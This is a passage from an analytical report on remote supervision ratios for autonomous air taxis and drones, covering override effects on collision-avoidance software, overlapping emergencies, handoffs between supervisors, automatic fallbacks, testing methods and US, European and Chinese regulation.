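Part of the harm from an interruption came from the drone being in a different place afterwards. To isolate the effect of memory, Conrad and colleagues put the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted one, without moving the drone. This alone raised the collision rate by 4.6%. Erasing the memory at handback also removed useful information and led to more collisions.

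Conrad and colleagues improved the software by telling it when it had been overridden. They gave it two extra inputs, the command it had proposed and a signal for whether someone had replaced that command, and tried three ways of combining this information with the memory. At best, later collisions fell from 15% of pairs to 4% and failed flights from 23% to 7%. The software without these inputs had also trained with interruptions, so that training alone does not explain the improvement.

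In a further test, one human operator intervened once per flight. Of the flights that would have succeeded without the intervention, about 65% failed with the ordinary software and 21% to 25% failed with the new designs. That is a large improvement, but one operator cannot represent supervisors in general, and a failure rate above 20% would be unacceptable with passengers on board.

The simulation was also far simpler than a flight over a city. The drone moved at 1.5 metres a second in a flat 20-by-20-metre area with ten other aircraft, and could only turn left or right. Conrad and colleagues expect no such memory problem in software that works out each manoeuvre from the current situation alone. An air taxi that follows a fixed route with conventional software may therefore avoid the problem.

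After an override, someone has to decide when the air taxi should return to its route. NASA's pilots sometimes turned back too early and often turned back late. Automatic return would remove most of the delay, but Monk and colleagues point out that the aircraft would need a path free of other traffic and a way to coordinate with air traffic control. Until aircraft can do this reliably, a supervisor who has overridden one air taxi needs to keep watching it after the danger has passed. If that takes another minute, the supervisor's other aircraft go without close attention for much longer than the 15 seconds it took to send the command.

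## Several emergencies at once and the handoff of aircraft between people

While a supervisor deals with an emergency on one air taxi, the others get little attention. The risk is small if emergencies are independent of each other, because a second one is unlikely in the same few minutes. But some events affect many aircraft at once, and no supervisor can give every affected aircraft full attention.

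### Independent failures and shared causes

An independent failure, such as a worn motor or a passenger's heart attack, affects one aircraft and does not make problems on the others more likely. Several aircraft can also have problems from a shared cause, such as a closed vertiport, sudden bad weather, or the loss of a datalink or navigation signal they all use.

Independent failures seldom overlap. Suppose each air taxi has one emergency per 100 flight hours, and each emergency occupies the supervisor for three minutes (0.05 hours). With N aircraft in the air, the number of times per hour that a second emergency begins during another is about:

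N × (N − 1) × 0.01² × 0.05

A supervisor of three aircraft would face overlapping emergencies about once in 33,000 hours. With ten aircraft, this would happen about once in 2,200 hours, or a little less than once in a working year. A company with fifty supervisors each handling ten aircraft would have an overlap nearly every week.

The formula does not apply to a vertiport closure, which affects all inbound aircraft at once. Suppose each aircraft needs a new destination within four minutes, and each decision takes the supervisor 40 seconds.

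| | 3 aircraft | 10 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft needs a decision | Done after 40 s | Done after 40 s |
| All aircraft need a decision | Last one done after 120 s | Last one done after 400 s |
| Decisions made within four minutes | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 |

If a company tested a ratio of one supervisor to ten aircraft with one failure at a time, its supervisors would meet every deadline with more than three minutes to spare, but they would miss four deadlines out of ten when the vertiport closed.

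The supervisor's options also depend on the shared cause. After a closure, the supervisor can still command every aircraft. A storm may close the alternative landing sites too, so the supervisor may have to change a decision that was right two minutes earlier. If a navigation signal fails, the map may show the aircraft in the wrong positions when the supervisor needs it to reroute them. If the datalink fails, the supervisor cannot command any of the aircraft and has to warn air traffic control about all of them.

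### Why dense traffic makes it worse

When a busy vertiport closes, more aircraft are already on their way to it. If half of its operations (takeoffs and landings) are landings, a ten-minute closure displaces one or two arriving aircraft at 20 operations an hour and five at 60. Aircraft displaced from a busy vertiport also have fewer places to go, because the neighbouring vertiports are probably busy as well.

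NASA observed this loss of room in its High Density Vertiplex project, which built a prototype air taxi system with vertiports, traffic management and small drones in place of the air taxis. *Airspace Performance Observations of Scalable Autonomous Operations in a High Density Vertiplex* (Hodell, Goodyear and Omar) describes a 2023 simulation in which an aircraft broke off its approach and the software searched the arrival schedule for another slot. The software found one at 20 operations an hour, found one after some delay at 40, and found none at 60. The simulation covered one scenario at only three traffic levels, so it does not show exactly when a schedule becomes too full. It also involved only one aircraft that needed a new slot, whereas a closure would leave several needing one.

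### The backlog after a three-minute emergency

An emergency also creates work that outlasts it, because the other aircraft's routine calls pile up while the supervisor is busy. The radio-call rates that Saephan and Sadler estimated for air taxis around San Francisco make it possible to work out how much. The calculation needs only two steps:

calls waiting = calls per second × 180 seconds

time to clear them = calls waiting × length of a call / (1 − utilisation)

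The division by 1 − utilisation allows for the new calls that arrive while the supervisor works through the old ones.

| | 4 aircraft | 10 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per second | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Average length of a call | 14.7 s | 14.0 s |
| Utilisation | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Calls waiting after three minutes | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Time to clear them | 70 s | Over 6 min |
| Time to clear them with 3 s between calls | 91 s | Over 13 min |

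With two and a half times as many aircraft, the supervisor needs more than five times as long to catch up, mostly because there is less spare time. A supervisor with four aircraft has 72% of each minute free for old calls, while one with ten has 32%. In the last row, each call also includes three seconds of switching time, which takes up much of the remaining spare time.

These figures illustrate how a backlog behaves, but nobody has measured one with real supervisors. The calculation assumes that the supervisor makes no routine calls during the emergency and must eventually make every call. In practice, people hurry, combine calls or skip some. But an aircraft flying at 120 knots covers six nautical miles in the three minutes when nobody calls for it. If it reaches the edge of controlled airspace without permission to enter, it may have to circle, which adds another task.

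If a second emergency began during those six minutes, the supervisor would already be behind. A company with ten aircraft per supervisor should therefore allow about nine minutes for each emergency, instead of three, when it estimates how likely two emergencies are to interfere with each other.

### How a handoff works

When one person faces several emergencies at once, the obvious remedy is to give some of the aircraft to someone else. A handoff is the transfer of responsibility for an aircraft from one person to another. Load shedding means handing off aircraft, or particular tasks, because of having too much to do.

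*Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, by Wolter and Davikoff, gives the most detailed account of how pilots might hand aircraft to one another. In May 2022, NASA researchers led six air traffic controllers, six commercial or remote pilots and one dispatcher through 25 hypothetical scenarios over eight days of online discussion. The group discussed large uncrewed aircraft, comparable to regional turboprops, that fly between airports, with pilot-to-aircraft ratios such as 1:2, 1:5 and 2:5. Their suggestions are informed opinion, and the researchers did not time any handoffs.

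For an unplanned handoff, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Offering. The supervisor notices that the work is becoming too much and offers an aircraft. A dispatcher who sees bad weather or a runway closure coming could prompt the offer earlier.
2. Finding a recipient. Software estimates everyone's workload and lists colleagues who have capacity and already work in the same area and phase of flight.
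3. Briefing. The recipient gets a checklist with the aircraft's position, altitude and speed, its past and expected clearances, anything abnormal, and nearby traffic. Software fills it in, and the recipient verifies it.
4. Accepting. The recipient reviews the flight before agreeing to take control and can refuse.
5. Transferring control. The recipient's station takes over the link to the aircraft. A US Army speaker at the m:N Working Group's meeting added that the system has to verify that this person is entitled to control it.

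The experts could not agree on when legal responsibility for an aircraft should pass from one supervisor to another. If it passes when the handoff is offered, the recipient may be responsible for an aircraft they have not yet looked at. Waiting until the recipient has had time to understand the situation leaves the first supervisor responsible for an aircraft that someone else is flying. The simplest rule would be for control and responsibility to pass together when the recipient explicitly accepts. Pilots who share a cockpit use a spoken exchange of this kind so that they don't each think the other is flying.

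The scheme also needs a rule for offers that nobody accepts. The aircraft should stay with the first supervisor, and the display should make this obvious, since a supervisor who has sent an offer may stop watching the aircraft. After a short time limit, the software should withdraw the offer and start an automatic fallback, such as holding or diverting.

*Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which high workload led to more handoffs. Operators are therefore most likely to need an unplanned handoff when they have the least time to brief the person taking over.

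Planned handoffs are easier because both people can prepare. Wolter and Davikoff assumed that different pilots would handle each flight on the ground, around an airport, and in cruise, so that each pilot would know the local weather and traffic. The experts wanted handoffs to happen in quiet places, shortly before the aircraft contacts its next controller. Some proposed that the receiving pilot watch the flight for a while before the handoff and the first pilot watch it afterwards, but others objected that this ties up two people and limits the number of aircraft per pilot.

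The system of planned handoffs would suit air taxis less well than cargo aircraft. Two handoffs add little work to a flight of several hours, but thirty air taxis on half-hour flights would together create two handoffs a minute. It makes more sense for one person to supervise an air taxi from takeoff to landing, as in Boeing's plan, and hand it over only at the end of a shift or when overloaded.

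### Handing over the troubled aircraft or the healthy ones

NASA's Langley Research Center and most of the pilots in Wolter and Davikoff's study took opposite views on which aircraft to hand over. Mike Politowicz told the m:N Working Group that Langley's approach is to hand over the "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it. This approach assumes that people can do the necessary tasks quickly and takes into account whether the problem needs sustained attention.

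The pilots generally preferred to keep the troubled aircraft and hand over the healthy ones. They argued that a new supervisor needs longer to understand an abnormal flight than a normal one, and that an emergency may not leave enough time. The first supervisor already knows what has happened and what they have tried. Boeing's suggestion to take some aircraft away from a supervisor who is following a controller's headings follows the same logic.

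Whether it is quicker to hand over the healthy aircraft or the troubled one depends on how many aircraft the supervisor has. Suppose a healthy aircraft takes 20 seconds to explain and a troubled one takes 60. A supervisor with three air taxis can hand over the two healthy ones in 40 seconds, which is faster than explaining the emergency. A supervisor with ten needs three minutes to hand over the nine healthy ones, which is as long as the emergency lasts in the backlog calculation. Software could transfer all nine with one click, but the recipient would still have to understand nine unfamiliar flights.

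At Boeing's ratio of 1:3, the pilots' preference looks better for urgent problems. Langley's approach looks better for larger fleets, especially when a problem will last, such as a weak battery on an aircraft that can still fly for ten minutes. Neither works if a decision is due within a minute, so the supervisor should make that decision and let the other aircraft wait.

The pilots also made an exception for busy airspace. A healthy aircraft approaching a major airport may be harder to explain than a troubled one cruising in a quiet area, and may need attention sooner. A fixed rule based only on the aircraft's health would sometimes put the wrong aircraft first.

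Langley's approach requires someone to be free to take over the aircraft in trouble. NASA's *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (2025) similarly discusses moving an aircraft from shared supervision to a dedicated remote pilot, but makes no recommendation. Wolter and Davikoff's experts showed little support for using standby pilots, because paying people to wait works against the purpose of sharing aircraft.

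That objection is weaker for a large company than for a small one. Adding a standby pilot would increase staff by 10% at a company with ten supervisors and 100 aircraft, but double it at a company with one supervisor and ten aircraft. With the emergency rate assumed earlier, 100 aircraft in the air would have one emergency an hour, which would occupy the standby pilot for three minutes. The pilot would be idle 95% of the time, which makes boredom and inattention more likely, and could take over only one aircraft when a vertiport closed.

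### When vertiports closed in NASA's flight tests

The flight campaign described by Schaefer, Petty and colleagues (2024) in *High Density Vertiplex* comes closest to a real test of several simultaneous diversions. Up to five 30-pound drones flew at once at Langley, and simulated aircraft filled the rest of a schedule of 60 takeoffs and landings an hour. Each drone had its own operator. A vertiport manager in the same building opened and closed the landing pads, and a fleet manager at NASA's Ames Research Center in California changed the routes and landing times. Fifteen NASA staff members took turns in these roles, according to McSwain, Schaefer and colleagues in *High Density Vertiplex*.

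The team handled a single emergency well. In one flight with four drones, the second drone's operator asked for an early landing. Twelve seconds later, the fleet manager told the operator of the drone ahead to break off its approach, and that operator sent the command four seconds later. The drone with the emergency landed 70 seconds early, and the one that gave way landed 50 seconds late.

Short closures also went smoothly, because the planners had left an empty slot in the schedule. When an imaginary animal ran onto the pads, two drones slowed from 14 to 10 knots and landed about a minute late. Schaefer and colleagues point out that with a full schedule, even this delay would have forced the drones to divert.

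Diversions took much longer than planned. In one flight, the first diverted drone was on its new route 54 seconds after the problem at the vertiport. For the second drone, the fleet manager chose a new destination within 17 seconds of the problem, but the drone took another 81 seconds to start flying there. The aircraft were only 60 seconds apart, so the 98-second delay was enough to bring the following aircraft too close. Schaefer and colleagues report that diversions often caused such conflicts.

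The hardest scenario was a long closure that required several drones to break off, slow down or divert. The team tried it five times.

| Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Three drones flew. One operator missed the message to divert and turned away late, towards another diverting drone. The test lead stopped the run. |
| 2 | One drone did not take off because of a sensor warning. The team stopped the run. |
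| 3 | One drone stopped in the air while its operator loaded a new route, and another came towards it. The test lead stopped the run. |
| 4 | One drone did not take off because of a sensor warning. The other diverted and landed alone. |
| 5 | Both drones diverted, but the software sent one far off course. Its operator noticed and skipped that part of the route. |

Schaefer and colleagues count four failures and one partial success. Two of the failures were faults on the ground unrelated to handling several aircraft, so the fairer count is two failures and one partial success in three real attempts, which is too few to estimate a failure rate. The drones also flew short routes at low speed with prototype software, so the delays would be different for air taxis.

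The failures are still informative because every drone had its own operator, so no operator had too many aircraft. The closure led to near-conflicts because the decision had to pass from the vertiport manager to the fleet manager, then to an operator, and then to the drone. An extra operator would not shorten that chain. In the first attempt, the weak point was an on-screen message that did not attract the operator's attention.

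In these tests, fleet managers had less workload and made fewer errors when they spoke to operators than when they used the software. Vertiport managers listened to the operators' conversations to understand why an aircraft was behaving unexpectedly. But one person can hold only one conversation at a time, so the project team still considers digital messages necessary for larger fleets. Schaefer and colleagues recommend alerts that are more noticeable and stay on the screen until the operator has had time to respond.

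Other tools were built for one problem at a time. The vertiport managers had to close each pad separately and asked for a button to close them all. *Progressive Development of Fleet Management Capabilities for a High Density Vertiplex Environment* (Hodell, 2024) reports that users questioned whether the fleet manager or the operator should choose a new route for a single flight. If a group of flights had to divert, the fleet manager would need a tool that uses automation to help plan for all of them together, because the best vertiport for one aircraft may be the only one that another can reach.

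### Does a pool of supervisors solve the problem?

A company could let a team share the whole fleet, with whoever is free taking the next task, instead of giving each supervisor a fixed set of aircraft. Aerospace America reports that Langley's operators could focus on only one issue at a time. A second person who can take the second issue is therefore valuable.

Queueing theory supports pooling aircraft between supervisors when tasks are independent. In the simple model used earlier, a radio call would wait about 30 seconds on average if two supervisors had ten air taxis each. If they shared all twenty, the average wait would fall to about 12 seconds for the same total workload, because a call would wait only when both were busy.

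That result assumes that supervisors can switch to a colleague's aircraft without losing time. If pooling adds three seconds to each call, for example to check what the colleague last told the controller, the average wait rises to about 35 seconds and the whole benefit is lost. A few extra seconds would matter less for tasks longer than a radio call, but those tasks would also need a longer briefing.

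Coordination takes time and can also fail. Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told the m:N Working Group that in some operations adding a second operator caused confusion because the operators' roles were not well defined. In a pool, two supervisors may answer the same alert, or each may assume the other has. Displaying the responsible supervisor's name beside every aircraft and open task would prevent some of these errors.

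There is little evidence on how much coordination adds to a crew's workload. Marshall, Sanderson and Neal (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach To Work Design for Crew*, write that how a crew should divide its work is still unknown, and they propose combining work analysis, computer models and experiments. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) uses a desktop simulation to study how operations become more complex when several operators coordinate several remotely piloted aircraft. Air taxi companies need this evidence because having two people supervise 20 aircraft (2:20) may demand more of each person than having one supervise 10 (1:10). Urban Air Mobility News reports that a subgroup of the m:N Working Group is focusing on best practices for roles and handoffs in remote crews.

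Pooling cannot help when one event makes every supervisor busy at once. If a closure means that all twenty aircraft need a new destination and each decision takes 40 seconds, two supervisors with ten aircraft each need 400 seconds, with or without pooling. If the closure affects only ten aircraft and they all belong to one supervisor, pooling cuts the time from 400 seconds to 200.

How a company assigns its aircraft therefore matters as much as whether it pools them. Wolter and Davikoff's experts wanted to seat pilots in groups by region, so that each group would share knowledge of the local weather and traffic. This makes handoffs easier, but a storm or closure in one region then affects everyone in the group. A company could reserve some help from supervisors in other regions, who would be free but would know less about the area. When a vertiport closes, it may be better to give these supervisors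 the healthy aircraft that are bound elsewhere.

### Handing tasks to the automation

A supervisor can also reduce their workload by leaving more to the automation. Zhang and colleagues studied when people would choose to do this, though not in an emergency. Ten people with a drone certificate or at least ten hours of flying experience watched videos of 6 and of 12 drones delivering parcels. For each of five stages, they marked on a scale from 0 to 100 whether they would rather do the work themselves or leave it to the automation.

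On a scale where 50 was neutral, participants leaned towards the automation for departure and cruise (84), return (84), planning before departure (70) and route planning (69). The average for delivery, 66, was not significantly above neutral. People who trusted the automation more were more willing to let it handle the cruise, delivery and return. Neither workload nor confidence in their own skill predicted their choice.

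If trust matters more than workload, a supervisor who distrusts the automation may keep tasks even when overloaded, and companies could not count on supervisors to shed work when they need to. But the study only weakly supports this. The participants had nothing to do but watch, and their workload did not differ significantly between 6 and 12 drones, so the researchers had little chance to detect an effect of overload. Some participants said six was already a lot and put the limit at four. The analysis also treated each person's two sessions as separate data points, which makes the findings look more certain than a sample of ten people justifies.

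### Automatic fallbacks

Everyone may be busy at once, so a fleet needs fallbacks that work without anyone deciding to use them. The simplest is to hold new departures, which keeps more aircraft from becoming involved and reduces the backlog of radio calls. Departure requests are one of the seven radio calls per flight in Saephan and Sadler's model. Without them, the backlog from a three-minute emergency with ten aircraft would clear in under four minutes instead of more than six. If controllers also agreed to drop the three reports that an aircraft is leaving an area, the backlog would clear in about a minute and a half.

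A supervisor in the middle of an emergency may forget to hold departures, so the rule should take effect automatically, for instance when a vertiport closes or when an alert has gone unanswered for a set time. False alarms are tolerable because holding departures only delays some passengers.

Planners can give each flight an alternative landing site and a checked route to it before takeoff, so that aircraft already in the air have somewhere to go. Checking routes beforehand can help avoid problems like those in the High Density Vertiplex tests, where routes that the software generated during flight took one drone closer to some trees than planned and sent another far to the east. After the first of these incidents, the team had an operator load a diversion route prepared in advance. The drones also carried Safe2Ditch for emergency landings.

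A planned alternative can fail if many flights share it. Suppose ten air taxis are bound for one vertiport and all have the same alternative, which has two pads. If the first vertiport closes, all ten aircraft head for those two pads at about the same time. Planners can avoid this by reserving a separate pad or landing time for each flight, but the reserved capacity earns nothing on ordinary days. The empty slot that saved the drones during the short closure also earned nothing on ordinary days, but it lost less revenue because less capacity was reserved.

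Waiting in the air is a useful fallback only where there is room. In the third attempt, the drone that stopped to load a new route became an obstacle for the one behind it. NASA's prototype vertiport had marked holding orbits, which keep waiting aircraft away from the approach, but each orbit has limited room and air taxis have limited battery power.

Losing the datalink is the hardest case for these fallbacks, because nobody can correct a bad plan once the aircraft has started to follow it. Each aircraft must have a landing site and landing time before the link fails, and its plan must not conflict with those of other aircraft that lose the link at the same time.

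## How a supervision ratio is tested and approved

Before an air taxi company can put three aircraft under one supervisor, it must convince a regulator that the arrangement is safe, even when a vertiport closes. Most of the experiments described so far compared fleet sizes with each other, but a regulator needs to know whether a particular ratio is good enough, which requires a pass/fail standard.

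### What a ratio has to survive

The supervisor has to handle normal flights from takeoff to landing, but researchers have mostly studied cruise. Adams and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications for A26, an ASSURE project on how one person can supervise several drones, and found very little work on takeoff and landing. Air taxis take off and land so often that a test confined to cruise would leave out much of the job.

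The supervisor also has to deal with a problem on one aircraft, such as a weak battery, without neglecting the others. A test should therefore score all three flights. A supervisor who saves one aircraft but lets another enter controlled airspace without permission fails. The test should also cover problems that overlap, including those with a shared cause, such as a vertiport closure.

Long quiet shifts take the most time to test. According to DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025), proposed US rules for drones would allow a 14-hour duty day. Researchers cannot learn from an hour in a simulator what a supervisor would notice near the end of such a day. Adding more surprises doesn't help, because the shift would no longer be quiet. With one surprise per eight-hour shift, researchers would need 2,400 hours of supervision to collect 300 responses.

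In all these situations, supervisors have to perform well and also feel comfortable. Several of Wing's pilots had a comfortable workload even as they left deliveries running in high winds. One useful criterion would be that the supervisor orders every diversion while the aircraft can still reach another vertiport with its reserve intact. Another would be that no command goes to the wrong aircraft. The company should set its criteria before the test, since afterwards it could describe almost any result as manageable. It should also give the same supervisors the same problems with only one aircraft each, to find out which mistakes come from the ratio.

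Even if a test of n exceptions produces no failures, the true chance of failure per exception, p, could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. This limit is the value of p at which the chance of handling all n exceptions without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 5%.

| Exceptions handled without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

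The formula assumes the results are independent. A hundred emergencies handled by three people are weaker evidence than a hundred handled by fifty, because each person's habits affect all of that person's results.

### What task models leave out

Companies usually start with task modelling because it is cheap. An engineer lists the supervisor's tasks, how long each takes and how much mental effort it requires, and software uses the list to simulate a shift. Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* describes using such software to find workload problems early in the design, before participants manage virtual aircraft in a simulator.

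The A26 team modelled one supervisor overseeing up to 100 delivery drones in cruise and ran 8,875 simulations without unexpected events. They then added lost command links, mid-air collisions and airspace emergencies. In the best case, a second supervisor who handled only such events took over the affected drones immediately, while in the worst case the first supervisor had to handle them.

Workload depended heavily on the procedure for handling an event. Lost links and collisions added more workload when the first supervisor had to handle them. Airspace emergencies reduced workload because drones landed or went to the second supervisor, which left the first with fewer to watch. A company that looked only at workload would therefore see an improvement when part of its fleet was forced to land, even though that is a serious event.

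The model of mind-wandering had a similar weakness. Adams and colleagues assumed that a distracted supervisor has 10% less workload and scans the drones 10% more slowly during a 30-second lapse and 50% more slowly during a two-minute one. Distraction therefore slightly improved the workload score. The model did not include a rate of missed events, so it could not show whether the supervisor would miss something.

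The simulated supervisor finished handling each event before returning to the other drones, because realistic multitasking was too difficult to simulate. When Adams later tested Wing's pilots, a model of this type predicted overload where the sensors showed a fairly low workload. Task models are useful for finding procedures that obviously take too long, but they are poor evidence that a ratio is safe.

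### Simulators, flight trials and service records

In a simulation with people, researchers can safely create as many emergencies as they like and catch mistakes that nobody thought to model. But participants know that nobody will die, and they usually expect something to go wrong. The A26 project was meant to include such a simulation, but the team dropped it in September 2021 to do more modelling, partly because no suitable system was available.

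The review also found weaknesses in earlier simulations. Participants generally had neither a drone certificate nor aviation experience, and most of the simulated aircraft did not fly realistically. Very few studies measured safety directly, for example by counting lost aircraft or airspace violations. None of the reviewed studies was a field study with missions like those companies plan.

Flight trials add wind, faulty sensors and real radio links. In NASA's vertiport tests, unscripted sensor warnings kept a drone on the ground in two of the five attempts at the hardest scenario. But a company cannot responsibly create two real emergencies at once with passengers on board, and waiting for two to coincide would take too long. The following table assumes that each supervisor always has three aircraft in the air and that, as in the earlier illustration, emergencies occur once per 100 flight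 hours, with each lasting three minutes.

| | Supervisor hours | Emergencies | Overlapping emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight trial | 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 |
| One year of service with 50 supervisors | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3 |

The trial has only a 3% chance of including an overlap. Regular service would provide far more evidence, but a company cannot start it at 1:3 until a regulator approves that ratio. The sensible approach is to start with one or two aircraft per supervisor and add another if the record is good. Experience at the lower ratio shows how often exceptions occur and how long they take, but not how well a supervisor copes with one more aircraft.

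Service records are also limited to what companies have to record. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists what drone companies would have to report under the proposed rules, including flight hours, unplanned landings, lost control or communication, and property damage above $500. Companies would also record the time, duration and assigned staff of every flight, so an investigator could work out how many drones a person had in the air when something went wrong. But the list would not require a report if a supervisor answered an alert dangerously late and the drone still got home. Regulators who want to compare ratios should also ask for response times.

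### The Wisk and NASA simulation

The closest thing to a test of an air taxi company's planned ratio is a simulation that Wisk (2026) announced with NASA on 15 July 2026. It lasted four days, according to Brinkmann in Aerospace America. Wisk supervisors monitored simulated flights between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport in California, which are about 65 kilometres apart, or less than 20 minutes at 120 knots.

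Each supervisor, working from Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, was to manage three aircraft. NASA provided air traffic controllers, who worked in a full-scale airport simulator at its Ames Research Center and communicated directly with the supervisors. The aircraft followed fixed routes under instrument flight rules, which airliners also use, and shared the airspace with conventional traffic. The controllers used their existing tools and procedures.

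Wisk and NASA wrote the scenarios together. Annie Cheng, who manages Wisk's operations programme, told Brinkmann that an emergency might involve breaking off an approach and landing elsewhere, and that one supervisor might have to handle more than one emergency at a time. The simulation is therefore a more relevant test for air taxis than the Wing study, which had no radio calls and no failing aircraft.

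Wisk has published much less than the team measured:

| | What the team measured or tried | What Wisk made public |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Response times | No times |
| Other tasks | Delays | No times |
| Situation awareness | Measured by an unstated method | No scores |
| Workload | NASA questionnaire and Bedford scale | No scores |
| Double emergencies | Included at least some | No number or outcomes |
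| Supervisors | Several took part | No number |
| Flights | More than one at a time | Wisk declined to give a number |
| Criteria for failure | Not stated | None |

In Brinkmann's account of the announcement, the simulation showed that one person can safely manage three aircraft. Wisk writes in its press release that the milestone "substantiates the feasibility" of the ratio and demonstrated safe handling of complex traffic situations. NASA is more cautious, writing in a research overview quoted in AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* that one pilot "could potentially manage multiple aircraft remotely" in the future.

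The simulation is better evidence that the ratio is feasible than that it is safe. Because live controllers used existing procedures, the simulation suggests that ordinary air traffic control does not rule out three aircraft per supervisor. But safety depends on how often things go wrong, and outsiders can't estimate that without knowing the number of emergencies and their outcomes. If supervisors handled 80 emergencies without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 4%. The supervisors also came from Wisk, so they may have known its system better than later recruits will.

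Wisk described the simulation as the first such study in controlled airspace, but pilots had already supervised air taxis there in the 2022 San Francisco simulation. Those pilots made frequent radio errors even with four aircraft, so an error count for three would be especially valuable. NASA's finding that more than four aircraft could be too many can't substitute for that count, because it is based on operators' opinions.

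A summary published with Daleo's article mentions plans to validate the ratio in real flights with Wisk's current aircraft. According to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight*, Wisk did not say when it might move from the simulator to flight.

### US rules for drones

The basic US rule sets the ratio at one to one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* prohibits anyone from steering, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one small drone at a time. The rule applies to the pilot in command even if that person never touches the controls, so better automation does not remove the limit. A company that wants a higher ratio under these rules needs a waiver from the FAA.

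DroneXL explains that companies can also deliver by drone under Part 135, a set of rules for commercial air carriers. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes the current system for flights beyond the operator's sight as a patchwork of waivers and exemptions. A ratio such as Zipline's 1:24 is therefore tied to one company's approvals, so a competitor cannot simply adopt it.

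The FAA wants to replace much of this patchwork with a general rule called Part 108, which it proposed in August 2025 in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. The proposed rules are "performance-based", which means they specify the result a company must achieve and give it more freedom in how to achieve it.

In Part 108, the "operations supervisor" is responsible for the company's whole drone operation. A "flight coordinator" would watch the aircraft and could give simple commands for speed, altitude and heading, but would have no joystick. The coordinator is therefore the counterpart of an air taxi supervisor.

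The proposal sets a general limit rather than a fixed ratio. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) summarises section 108.210(b) as prohibiting a company from assigning a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, as assessed by FAA-approved standards. This is a clear improvement on a limit based on average workload because it includes emergencies. The difficulty is in writing the standards, which would have to specify which emergencies to test and what counts as managing them safely.

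According to its fact sheet, the FAA would evaluate each plan to fly multiple drones individually. DroneXL reports that the manufacturer would determine whether a coordinator may supervise more than one aircraft. These accounts are compatible if the manufacturer sets an upper limit and the FAA then judges each company's plan. But manufacturers have a commercial interest in high limits, because an aircraft that needs fewer staff is easier to sell.

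The proposal is also unclear about when a coordinator is required. The fact sheet lists the coordinator as a required position for companies with an operating certificate, which the FAA would demand for riskier operations. DroneXL, however, reads the proposal as requiring a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions do. If the FAA accepted an aircraft that needs no coordinator, a limit on aircraft per coordinator would not apply. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts consider the proposal inconsistent about when one person may oversee a whole fleet.

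The proposal does set fixed limits on fleet size, but these are not supervision ratios. Nilsson lists a maximum of 100 aircraft for a company with a package delivery permit, the simpler type of authorisation. That limit would not depend on how many coordinators the company had.

The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, in *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight”* (2025), objects that the proposed five hours of experience for coordinators is too low and points out that other commercial operations require at least 25 hours of revenue flying with a check pilot. The unions' letter does not discuss how many aircraft one person can supervise, but experience affects that too. If a company tests a ratio with people who have used its system for years, the result may not apply to a coordinator with five hours of experience.

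Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the rule was still with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal regulations and had received it on 10 July. The final limits may differ from the proposed ones.

The proposal would not settle the ratio for air taxis because, as DLA Piper notes, it does not allow drones to carry people. It also covers only flights at or below 400 feet, well below the altitudes in Boeing's plan. The FAA could later apply the same general limit to air taxis, but the evidence would have to come from passenger operations.

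### Europe and China

The European Union also regulates drones by the risk of the operation, which Regulation 2019/947 classes as open, specific or certified. In the specific category, a company usually needs an authorisation based on an assessment of its planned flights. Drones that carry people belong to the certified category, in which regulators certify both the aircraft and the company. A supervision ratio would be part of the safety case for such an operation.

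China has more experience with passengers. EHang's flights in Hefei give its aircraft a substantial service record, but they are evidence for a supervision ratio only if one person on the ground was responsible for several aircraft at once. Five thousand flights with one aircraft in the air at a time would not test a 1:3 ratio. Comparing EHang with Wisk would require the number of aircraft per supervisor on each flight and a record of what happened when two aircraft needed help at once.

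### Approving an operation or a number

Regulators can set one ratio for every operator, as the US rule for small drones does, or approve each operation as a whole, as Part 108 would largely do. The A26 results support approving the whole operation. In the models, supervisors with the same number of drones had very different workloads depending on whether a colleague took over the drones in trouble, so a ratio that is safe with that colleague on duty may be unsafe otherwise.

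Adams and colleagues also identified nine ways to reduce hazards:

- the design of the workspace, the control station, the display and the procedures
- training
- the drones' own autonomy
- support for decisions
- support from the organisation
- the choice of staff

A limit on the number of aircraft affects none of these directly. For example, the team found 78 possible causes of bad decisions. Eighteen involved interaction with automation, and 14 of those came from people misunderstanding the automation or misplacing their trust in it. Better training or a clearer display might correct those 14 even if the ratio stayed the same.

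The number of aircraft still matters. In A26's other model, one person supervised up to 11 drones that set controlled fires along a ridge, and the number of drones affected workload more than anything else the team varied. This evidence is limited because the team built the model so that monitoring more drones takes more effort. But it fits the earlier finding that the number matters more when each aircraft adds its own tasks.

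NASA's m:N Working Group, which includes members from government, industry and academia, is working on how to assess multi-aircraft operations. Aptima reports that by July 2025 its paper on evaluation methods was nearly finished and that the group had discussed a framework for these operations. The group also set up new subgroups, including one on validation and verification (checking that a system meets its requirements and does its job in practice) and one on design, co-led by a Wisk employee. Regulators should set the pass mark themselves because companies, although they have the technical knowledge needed, benefit from tests they can pass.

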